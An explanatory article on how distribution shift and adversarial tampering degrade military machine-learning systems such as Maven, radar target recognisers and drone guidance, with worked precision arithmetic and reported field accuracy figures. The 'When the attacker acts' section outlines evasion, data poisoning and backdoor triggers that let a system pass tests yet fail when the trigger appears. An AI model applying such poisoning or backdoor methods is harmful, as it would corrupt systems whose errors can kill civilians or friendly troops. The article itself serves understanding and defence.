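# Distribution shift and data poisoning in military machine learning

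## How a learned military system depends on its data

Machine learning is a way of building software from recorded examples. Without it, a programmer who wanted software to find tanks in aerial photographs would have to write rules about turrets, tracks and shadows. With machine learning, engineers collect many photographs and people mark which ones contain a tank. These marked photographs are the training data. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly agree with the marks. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like, so the system's only basis for telling a tank from a barn is what those photographs happened to contain.

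This works well as long as later photographs resemble the training data. In war they often don't, for two reasons. Operations take a system into places, seasons and situations that its training data doesn't cover, a mismatch engineers call distribution shift. An enemy also has good reason to tamper with what the system receives, which is called evasion, or with what it learns from, which is called data poisoning.

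### Where armed forces use such systems

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, a US targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to pick out possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an image-analysis component trained on millions of labelled images and another component that recommends which weapon to assign to which target. The second component makes Maven a decision-support system, meaning software that combines data and proposes assessments, targets or plans to a human. As of March 2026, Maven also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude. *More than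 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of users had doubled since January. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Palantir says that humans select and approve the targets.

Radar target recognition does a similar job with radio echoes, which pass through cloud and darkness. In drone guidance, the learned system runs on the aircraft. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes software that compares camera images with stored examples and steers the aircraft towards a match. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes a more limited version, "target lock", which many Ukrainian drones have. The pilot picks the target, and if Russian jamming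 cuts the link, the software keeps tracking it through the last seconds of flight. Other learned systems sort intercepted signals or watch computer networks for intruders. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists malware and network traffic among the kinds of data for which researchers have already developed attacks.

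### From recorded examples to a fielded system

Developers normally divide their labelled examples into three parts. They use the training set to fit the system's parameters. They use the validation set to compare versions of the system and decide, for instance, when to stop training or how confident the system must be before it raises an alert. They keep the test set unused until the end so that it gives a fair measure of performance. Scores on the other two sets tend to be too high, because a system with millions of parameters can partly memorise its training examples, and because developers who pick the version with the best validation score are partly selecting for luck.

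The procedure is stricter for safety-critical systems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a life cycle in which developers first write a description of the environment the system should work in, then collect data and train the system. Testers from outside the development team then try to find the limits of its performance. If the system fails, the developers collect more data or rewrite the requirements. Once it passes, they deploy it with a monitor that checks whether the design assumptions still hold.

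Monitoring a fielded system's performance is hard because images that arrive during an operation, unlike test examples, don't come with correct answers. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes the same problem for radar, where computing an error rate requires the true answer for each echo, which is generally unavailable in the field. Unless someone checks what was actually on the ground, the test score remains the last measurement of the system's performance.

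### A vehicle detector in numbers

A hypothetical detector marks tanks in overhead images, which software has cut into small square tiles. The test set holds 10,000 tiles, and 100 of them contain a tank. The detector finds 90% of the tanks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other tiles.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile contains a tank | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Tile contains no tank | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
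| All tiles | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The **detection rate**, usually called recall in the research literature, is the share of tank tiles that produce an alert, here 90 out of 100. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of tank-free tiles that produce an alert, here 99 out of 9,900. **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%.

When empty tiles outnumber tank tiles 99 to 1, a detector that finds nine tanks in ten and wrongly flags one empty tile in a hundred will produce more false alerts than correct ones. In 10,000 tiles, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 tank tiles and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 empty ones, so 52% of its alerts would be false. Readers can easily mistake "1% false alarms" for the share of alerts that are false, when it is the share of empty tiles that are flagged.

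Writing $d$ for the detection rate, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ for the share of tiles that contain a tank, the general relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.48.$$

Precision therefore depends on how common tanks are on the battlefield, which has nothing to do with the detector's quality. Overall accuracy, the figure people quote most readily, is nearly useless here. This detector is right on 9,891 tiles, or 98.9%, while a broken detector that never raised an alert would score 99%.

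### What a test score promises

A distribution, in the sense that matters here, is how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting, together with its correct answer. Desert tiles from July have one distribution and forest tiles from January have another. Let $L(f(x), y)$ be the penalty when the system $f$ receives input $x$ and the correct answer is $y$: say 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The true error in a setting with distribution $P$ is the average penalty over everything that setting could produce, and a test estimates it by averaging over $n$ recorded examples:

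$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i).$$

As $n$ grows, the right-hand side approaches the left-hand side, but only for the distribution that supplied the examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines "no shift" as the case where the joint distribution of inputs and answers is identical in training and in use. In that case, a good score carries over to use. When the two distributions differ, the measured error is accurate only for the distribution that supplied the examples.

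More test data from the same conditions does not establish how well the system works in other conditions. With 100 tanks in the test set, the 90% detection rate has an uncertainty from chance of about 3 percentage points, since $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$. With 10,000 tanks, the uncertainty shrinks to 0.3 points. But if every tank in the set stood in a summer desert, the larger test only measures desert performance more precisely, and the detection rate in a snowy forest remains unknown.

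Hodge and colleagues call the belief that training, testing and operational data all share one distribution the "closed-world assumption". Developers rarely defend it explicitly, but they routinely adopt it by shuffling one set of recordings and setting part of it aside as the test set, which makes the test data resemble the training data. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from the US Defense Department and West Point, presents a dataset for testing detectors both in their training conditions and in mixed weather. The team trained six detectors on simulated aerial images, five with one dominant weather effect each and one with clear conditions. They tested each detector on 100 new images from its own conditions and on three larger sets that mixed several weather effects. Testing in the training conditions is routine, but the mixed-weather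 results are closer to what a commander would want to know, and every detector did worse on the mixed sets.

Public benchmarks, the shared test sets that researchers use to compare systems, have the same limitation. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) illustrates this with a search-and-rescue drone. Coastal scenes from one well-known image collection represent the drone's training data, and coastal scenes from another represent what it encounters after deployment. The images look different even though they share the same label.

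Biased data collection can also give a model a high test score for the wrong reason. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Its sick samples came from patients and its healthy ones from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet without detecting the disease, and a test set drawn from the same groups would have confirmed the near-perfect result. The chapter also retells a well-known story in which the US Army trained a tank detector that learned to tell morning shadows from midday ones instead. It gives no source for the story, which is best treated as folklore, but the story illustrates the same problem as the blood test.

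### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians can split the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and answers $y$ into a pair of factors. One option is to multiply the frequency of each input, $p(x)$, by the probability of each answer given that input, $p(y \mid x)$. The other is to start from the share of each class, $p(y)$, and multiply it by the distribution of inputs within that class, $p(x \mid y)$. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

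In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, while the correct answer for each input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, if the training data covered a region only in summer, a tank there under snow should still be labeled a tank, but the pixels are unlike anything in the training data. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including a degraded camera, heavier fog than the designers planned for, and deliberate use of a system outside its intended environment.

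In **label shift**, the share of each class, $p(y)$, changes, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, tanks become rarer when the enemy withdraws most of its armour. The detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, but precision falls because $\pi$ in the formula above has fallen.

In **concept shift**, the correct answer for a given input changes, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes. Suppose a system separates military from civilian vehicles, and an armed group starts moving rockets in a common model of civilian truck. Images of the truck look the same as before, but the old answer is now wrong. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to detect from outside the system. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats, while the pictures stay the same. Inspecting the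 pictures could not reveal the change. Detecting the change in how the trucks are used likewise requires other information, such as an intelligence report.

Authors use these terms differently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that was missing from the training data, while Tamang and colleagues count new classes as concept shift. In the narrower sense of label shift, only the shares of known classes change, so the two rates stay the same and precision can be recalculated. This does not work for a wholly new type of vehicle. Real campaigns will mix these kinds of shift. For example, a winter offensive can bring snow, more tanks and requisitioned trucks in the same week.

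Distribution shift also affects language models in decision-support systems, even when users try to adapt them by putting worked examples in the prompt. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments on models that handle both text and images, in which such examples helped considerably with unfamiliar material. However, the method was vulnerable when the examples differed from the test cases in setting or in the share of each class.

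### When the attacker acts

Unlike weather, an enemy has a reason to make the detector fail. Vassilev and colleagues sort the enemy's options by the stage at which they take effect.

In an **evasion attack**, the attacker changes the input to a trained system without altering the system itself, for example by putting a misleading pattern on a vehicle's roof. In **data poisoning**, the attacker adds or alters some of the examples the system learns from during training, perhaps by changing their labels. A **backdoor** requires action both during and after training. The attacker first plants examples that tie a chosen signal, the trigger, to a wrong answer, and later displays the trigger in the field. The system behaves normally until the trigger appears.

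An ordinary test gives little protection against any of these attacks, because it measures average performance on naturally occurring inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. An enemy who learns that a certain pattern fools the system can put it on every tank in a column, even if it would occur by accident in only one image tile in a billion. A backdoored system can get an excellent score because the test set doesn't contain the trigger. And if poisoned examples entered the data before developers split it into training and test sets, both sets may contain the same false labels, so that the test marks wrong answers as correct.

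### UNIDIR's four requirements and the "known unknowns"

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says the data an autonomous military system collects must be complete, relevant, accurate, and aligned with the data used to develop and test the system. These requirements apply to data collected during use, so a perfect training set does not satisfy them. For the vehicle detector, a tile half hidden by cloud is incomplete, a sharp image of the wrong valley is irrelevant to the mission, and a tile with falsified coordinates is inaccurate. An image from a new type of sensor can meet the first three requirements and still fail the fourth, because the development data contained nothing like it.

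Alignment is the same-distribution assumption stated as an operational requirement. Holland Michel argues that conditions in war will repeatedly violate it, because a battlefield always contains more variety than the limited sample on which developers built and tested the system. The resulting failures are "known unknowns", meaning that people can know failures will occur but not what they will be. When UNIDIR (2021) announced the study, Holland Michel described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

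Some failures of a learned system are foreseeable. Anyone can predict that a detector trained only on summer data will have trouble in snow, and can test it there. The particular inputs that cause an error are harder to foresee, and those are what matter to the people relying on the system. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two hypothetical cases. If testing has shown that a targeting camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers know to look out for it. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people, and testing never turned up a similar error, they have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

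## Why military operations differ from the training data

Major wars are rare, so developers mostly build military systems from data from exercises, past campaigns and peacetime photographs. The tanks on an exercise range are usually friendly, clean and undamaged, and their crews don't need to hide to survive. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, accepts that ranges and exercises can supply training data for some tactical situations, but expects systems trained this way to meet many surprises in combat. Past campaigns supply data from real fighting, but usually against a different enemy in a different place. World Politics Review's *Predicting Military Performance Can’t Be Perfect. But It Can Be Better* recounts how the military historian Michael Howard compared forecasting wartime performance to sailing through a "fog of peace" from the firm ground of the last war to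 the unknown shore of the next.

Because such events are rare, there are also few cases on which to test a system. Suppose a decision-support system warns of invasions and would have given the right answer in nine of ten past crises. By the formula used earlier for the tank detector, that 90% has an uncertainty of about 9 percentage points from chance alone. The formula also assumes that the ten crises came from one distribution, which few historians would accept. Human forecasts are hard to evaluate too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, notes that the events are too rare for easy statistical evaluation and that the most important judgements are often classified.

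### Equipment that nobody has recorded

A vehicle detector needs many images of each vehicle, from different angles and in different light. Developers may have only a few parade photographs of a new enemy tank. An intelligence agency may hold better images, but the contractor training the detector may not have access to them because they are classified.

This problem is older than machine learning. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Lindsay revisits his objections. Parnas argued that programmers cannot write fire-control software without assuming certain characteristics of enemy weapons, because the software relies on those assumptions to recognise targets and filter out noise. The enemy can change some of those characteristics on the day of battle. Parnas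 also observed that military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field, with programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Parnas was writing about hand-coded rules, which an engineer can at least read. In a learned system, the assumptions about the enemy are implicit in the choice of training examples, and a missing vehicle type is harder to notice than a wrong line of code.

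### Changes in the scene and the sensor

Theatre and season are the obvious sources of covariate shift. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from those conditions. Data also shifts gradually as landscapes in satellite images change over the years and dirt builds up on sensors. An update to a sensor's software can shift the data too, which is easy to overlook because an update that sharpens the picture for a human analyst also changes the pixel values the detector receives.

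Combat changes how vehicles look, since smoke hides parts of them and blast changes their outlines. Damage can also change the correct answer. A system that marks tanks should still mark a knocked-out one, but a system that proposes targets should not propose it. If the hull looks almost intact from above, the second system should give a different answer for nearly the same image, which is concept shift.

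Jamming changes the signal before it reaches any learned component. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a University of Turku doctoral dissertation by a former naval officer, describes a familiar way to prepare an air raid. Jammers slowly increase the background noise, the defender's radars raise their detection thresholds in response, and the attackers can then get closer before the radars detect them.

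### How operations change the enemy

Successful strikes change the mix of targets that remain. Suppose 100 enemy tanks stand in the open, where the detector finds 90% of them, and another 100 stand under trees, where it finds 30%. On the first day it finds 120 of the 200, or 60%, and aircraft destroy all 120. That leaves 10 tanks in the open and 70 under trees. On the second day the same detector should find, on average, 9 of the 10 and 21 of the 70, or 37.5% of the total. The rate falls because the strikes destroyed mostly tanks that were easy to find, even though the detector and the enemy's tactics have not changed.

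An enemy who works out what the detector relies on will move the last ten tanks under the trees as well, and may use decoys and other deception. Lindsay expects adversaries to go further and shift the fighting to regions and classes of target that AI systems have not been trained on. Some may avoid battle with automated forces altogether and drag the war out or attack civilians. Lindsay also points out that if AI does speed up war, as some hope, the faster pace would undercut the AI systems themselves, because machine learning works best when the pattern to be learned changes slowly.

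An adversary can influence the training data in peacetime, while developers are still collecting it. Vasankari suggests that an adversary that knows it is being observed could use different camouflage in exercises or publish misleading doctrine. Unlike patients and hospitals, who usually want medical records to be accurate, a foreign army has good reason to want the data about it to be wrong.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument

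In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) use these difficulties to make a general argument about where military AI will work. Commercial machine learning has made statistical prediction easier, which has made the good data and clear judgement it needs more valuable. Both may be scarcer in war, or missing. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore argue that greater reliance on AI will make people more important to military power.

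The reasoning comes from economics. An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, so labelling an image tile and forecasting an attack both count. Judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth. When the price of a good falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Cheaper prediction likewise increases demand for data and judgement.

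In the notation of the previous section, judgement sets the penalty $L$ and data stand in for the distribution $P$. An online shop can specify both well, because it records millions of purchases and knows that it wants more of them. A commander has patchy data that the enemy may have manipulated. People may also disagree about how much risk to civilians is acceptable to destroy one rocket launcher, and their judgement can change during a campaign.

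The 2020 essay sorts military tasks by these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Automation works well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

The top right cell, which combines a clear goal with poor data, is the dangerous one. People are tempted to automate a task when its goal is clear, but poor data then cause the machine to target the wrong things, such as civilians or friendly troops.

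Maven reportedly helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran, which shows that targeting at that scale is feasible. It doesn't show whether the data were good enough, because the count leaves out how many of the targets were the right ones. Maven's place in the table is also debatable. If people select and approve the targets, as Palantir says, it belongs with intelligence and planning, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to help as long as people put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing it. If approval becomes a formality, Maven belongs in the top right cell.

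### Tasks stable enough for learning

By the same argument, machine learning should succeed at some military tasks, and maintenance is a good test case. Lindsay uses a list of eight conditions that favour machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The condition that a task should not need long chains of reasoning or broad background knowledge is dated, because current language models handle a good deal of both. The conditions about data are still relevant. A suitable task has well-defined inputs and outputs, many recorded examples, clear feedback and a pattern that changes slowly, and it tolerates some error.

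Predicting when an aircraft engine needs a new part meets the conditions for machine learning fairly well. The inputs are temperatures, vibrations and flying hours. Mechanics later open the engine and record what they find, which provides the correct answer that is hard to get for an image of a distant valley. Many engines are of the same type and run in peacetime, and an enemy has little influence over how their bearings wear. A false alarm leads only to an extra inspection.

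Even for maintenance, peacetime data are a less reliable guide in war. Aircraft fly more hours, perhaps from dusty airstrips, and crews postpone inspections. Shrapnel causes failures that the peacetime records don't contain. Supply forecasting is even more vulnerable, because ammunition use depends on how the enemy fights, and the enemy can destroy depots. Lindsay argues that logistics and administration suit AI because rules and standard procedures shield them from the turbulence of battle. If so, the advantage should shrink as the fighting gets closer to the depot. Lindsay also expects many routine tasks to be difficult to automate fully.

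Well-structured records can also be false. In a commentary for CEPA, a policy research centre, Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish recall the fall of Mosul in 2014. US Central Command believed that Iraqi forces would repel a few thousand Islamic State fighters, but the Iraqi figures included "ghost soldiers", who took half their salary in return for not turning up. Personnel records are the kind of structured administrative data on which automation should do well. Yet a system trained on these records would have learned the wrong strength for its own side, even without enemy tampering.

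### Novelty as a violated assumption

The US defence research agency DARPA has completed a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), which aimed to measure novelty and build AI systems that respond to it. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page lists an adversary's unexpected actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain among the conditions that troops commonly face and AI systems handle badly.

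*Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022) applies a definition of novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions" to an air mission. An AI agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store guarded by surface-to-air missiles. Its risk map is based on an assumed missile range, and it plans a route just outside that range. But the enemy's missiles turn out to have a longer range. The route that the agent rates as low-risk is therefore within their range, even though the launcher may look the same and stand in the same place.

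This definition differs usefully from the statistical idea of distribution shift, which compares two collections of cases and so takes a fair number of cases from the new conditions to measure. A single missile that flies too far is enough to break an assumption. The definition also covers changes that no camera would record. In another example from Chadwick and colleagues, missile sites that had been defending the store receive orders to hunt the jet instead. However, the definition works best when somebody has written the assumptions down. The slides' planning agent has an explicit missile range, whereas an image detector's assumptions are spread across its parameters.

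Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, built an agent for similar missions in military simulators. The standard planners in those simulators failed completely when novelty appeared. The new agent, based on a framework called HYDRA, keeps an explicit model of the mission and uses it to predict how a battle should end. After each battle it computes an inconsistency score, which for one battle is proportional to

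$$\sum_{a} \lVert s_a^{\text{observed}} - s_a^{\text{expected}} \rVert .$$

Here $s_a$ is a list of numbers describing the final state of unit $a$, and the bars denote the distance between the observed list and the expected one. A score above a set threshold means the difference is probably too large to come from sensor noise or chance. The agent then changes values in its model in small fixed steps, searching for a set of changes that makes its predictions match the observations. For example, if missiles keep shooting down aircraft beyond their supposed range, one such change would be to increase that range in the model.

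The method has two drawbacks in a real war. Because the check comes after the battle, the first sign of a longer missile range may be a lost aircraft. The repair also adjusts only the variables that the designers put into the model, so it can correct the range of a known missile but cannot add a kind of weapon that the model has no variable for.

### What armed forces record and what they lose

Vasankari describes military data as both abundant and scarce. Sensors produce vast quantities, but little of this becomes training data, partly because of secrecy. Many military systems have no connection to the internet, which protects them from intrusion but also makes it hard to copy their data into a training database. Armed forces may also prefer to keep data in fragments, so that an enemy who steals one part doesn't get the rest. This fragmentation can make it hard for developers to find out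 which data exist.

The other reason is habit, since armed forces tend to use data once, for the task at hand. Supervised learning needs pairs of an input and a correct answer, but military archives often keep only one of the two. When a system stores a sensor recording, it usually loses the operator's interpretation. When it stores the analysed result, the raw recording may be gone, so nobody can check the answer.

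Vasankari saw some of this during ten days in the Kyiv region in July 2025. Drone pilots' stations could record video, but apparently nobody was using the recordings afterwards in a coordinated way. Only a few companies said they collected field data for machine learning. Vasankari calls this analysis largely speculative, since the subject was sensitive and the visit covered a small part of the war. Still, it suggests that even an army in daily combat can be short of usable examples.

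For a study of Baltic Sea mines in the dissertation, the Finnish Navy supplied 1,299 sonar images of mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks, or about 325 per class on average. Maven's image-analysis component, by contrast, was trained on millions of labelled images. Vasankari and three colleagues enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images and tried several models. They got their best accuracy, 73.29%, by combining three models and treating mines and mine-like objects as one class, as naval practice does.

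Allies with scarce data could train a model together through federated learning, which the dissertation recommends for military models. Each participant trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the parameters. This avoids some of the problems caused by secrecy, but it doesn't remove the differences between the participants' data. If one navy records sonar in shallow, cluttered water and another in the open ocean, their updates to the shared model can conflict.

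### Synthetic data and pretrained models

Synthetic data are examples that a simulator or a generative model produces, rather than ones a sensor records. They are attractive for military work because a simulator can show an enemy tank in snow at dusk a thousand times. It also labels each image automatically and correctly, since it placed the tank. Ngu and colleagues used a simulator to set the weather in their aerial images.

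A simulator reflects its makers' beliefs about the enemy, which may be wrong. Suppose they give a missile a range of 40 kilometres when it really flies 60. An agent trained on a million simulated missions will then learn that a route 45 kilometres away is safe. Varying the range from mission to mission is a sensible hedge against errors in quantities the makers have thought of, but it doesn't help with a weapon they haven't heard of. Synthetic data are therefore much more promising for known conditions, such as snow, than for unexpected enemy capabilities.

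Simulated opponents have a similar weakness, because they can adapt only with moves that the simulator allows. Vasankari reports a naval game set in the Baltic, on a 100-by-100 grid, in which three Blue ships fought three Red ones. Blue first trained against fixed Red tactics, then Red trained against Blue, and finally Blue trained against what Red had learned. One algorithm settled on crude head-on attacks. Another found plans that a naval officer would recognise, such as holding some ships back among the islands. Training against an enemy who adapts within these limits is still better than training against one who never adapts.

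Researchers know little about how much of what a system learns in simulation carries over to operations. The same dissertation reviews 20 applications of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in military decision support. Nearly all relied on purpose-built simulators, and none had been deployed. The sonar accuracy was also lower than in studies that used cleaner or synthetic images. Those studies differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to synthetic data alone, but it is a reason to distrust a high score from a simulator.

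Developers can also work around the shortage by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large general collection and adjusting it with a smaller military one. Every company Vasankari met in Ukraine that was developing automatic tracking and engagement used this method or something close to it, mostly with YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. Vasankari concludes that fine-tuning generally gets results faster than building a specialised model from scratch, if developers have the expertise, the computing infrastructure and some data from the relevant field. The need for relevant data matters because the neural networks in the sonar study were also pretrained, and their accuracy was still 73.29%.

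Large language models have far broader knowledge, which should help with conditions that are new to an army but familiar to others. They are less likely to help with a classified weapon or last week's change in enemy tactics, because their training text probably doesn't cover them. Vasankari and a co-author reviewed 29 publications from 2022 to early 2025 on generative AI in military use and found that the studies relied on unclassified data and simulators. In some of them, systems that proposed courses of action sped up planning but could also raise friendly casualties. Maven has since used a language model in wartime, so the published experiments lag behind practice.

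Both approaches still require real examples for testing. A hundred real images of a new enemy tank are very few for training, but by the earlier calculation they make a fairly informative test set. A developer with only those hundred therefore has good reason to train on synthetic images and keep the real ones for the test.

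## How far performance falls when conditions change

The most quoted measurement comes from a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described in 2021. The developers first gave an experimental target recogniser slanted views from a sensor that was searching for one surface-to-surface missile. They then switched to a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put accuracy after the switch at about 25%, according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

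The 90% in the headline was the system's confidence in its own answers, not an earlier test score, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. Simpson gave no figure for the original conditions, and the article says only that the system had performed well, so the size of the fall is unknown. The shift was mainly covariate shift, since a missile seen from above is still a missile but produces different pixels. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered performance.

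### Maven outside the desert

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that a week into the first combat trials, Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But more than half of its detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

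The two numbers may describe different versions of the software, or both could be true of the same version. For example, the vehicle detector in the first section is right on 98.9% of tiles, yet 52% of its alerts are false. A percentage for Maven means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of, and press reports seldom include that information.

Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms came to work well enough over desert, but that their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine in 2022, Manson said, the algorithms failed on tanks and on objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. They also couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage.

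Snow and green backgrounds are covariate shift. The missing turrets are concept shift, like the knocked-out tanks in the previous section, so more pictures of snow would not have fixed the errors they caused.

The US team gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked its suppliers for better algorithms. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how companies such as Microsoft and Amazon retrained their algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to recover, though Manson stresses that this took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war. By May 2022, Kraus recounts, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians with Maven's help. On its busiest day it passed on 267.

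*NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article (York, 2024), relays Bloomberg figures for a later stage. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow. The article gives no figure for soldiers in snow. Snow hides tanks from people too, so some of Maven's drop may come from images in which nobody could have found the tank.

All these percentages come from old versions of the software and are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy over Iran in 2026. More recent accounts give fewer figures. Since 2023 the Pentagon has collected a large set of images of Chinese ships, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm recognising a Chinese destroyer. Manson nevertheless told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still not where anyone would want it. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson gives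 one reason, which is that spray on the lens of a drone boat could sometimes stop the algorithm from tracking a ship.

### Radar recognisers trained on simulated images

Radar studies are better controlled, because researchers can keep the vehicles the same and change only how the images are made. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into a picture. The two dominant public datasets are MSTAR, which contains measured images of military vehicles, and SAMPLE, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. SAMPLE pairs about 1,300 measured images of ten vehicle types with simulated images of the same vehicles. Training on the simulated images and testing on the measured ones creates an almost pure covariate shift.

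On that test, the best models in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reached roughly 90% accuracy. The researchers then used measured images in which the vehicle was not exactly aligned with its position in the simulated ones. For two of the ten types, the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the computer models used in the simulation also no longer matched the vehicles the radar had measured. The best accuracy fell to 49%.

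When the researchers randomly shifted the training images by small amounts, the best result rose to 66%. Much of the loss seems to have come from vehicles being slightly off-centre, which would hardly affect a human analyst. Even this harder test was very favourable, according to the paper, because the radar viewed the vehicles from only a 70-degree arc and three-quarters of the simulated images still matched the real vehicles.

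SAMPLE also makes simulated data look more useful than it would be in practice. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), SAMPLE's makers used detailed records of the measured vehicles to match the simulated images to the real ones as closely as possible. Such records are unlikely to be available for an enemy's vehicles. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) points out that the simulator treated the ground as a uniform rough surface, so the background differs from measured terrain in grain and brightness. A network that uses the background to identify vehicles will make errors on real images even if the simulated vehicle is perfect.

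Newer methods have narrowed the gap. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), Camus, Houssay and colleagues trained models on images from two simulators that simplify physics in different ways. The models correctly identified almost 88% of measured MSTAR images. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) reported almost 90% on real measurements for a separate task, finding a vehicle in a larger scene. The test scenes combined measured vehicles with separately measured backgrounds because suitable recordings were lacking. Both results suggest that simulation can replace a good deal of real data for vehicles whose shape is known.

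However, a high score on MSTAR may come from a test that involves little shift. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses 3,112 training images, taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and 2,778 test images taken at 15 degrees. Its table lists one serial number for each vehicle type, so the same individual T-72 appears in both sets. A model could do very well on this test and still fail to recognize another T-72 with a fuel drum on the back.

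### From simulator to cockpit

A system that flies an aircraft is harder to score than one that labels images, because there is no record of the correct manoeuvre for each moment. The best-known case is the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how developers took AI agents that had flown simulated dogfights, loaded them onto the aircraft in December 2022 and flew it over several days. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* notes that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently.

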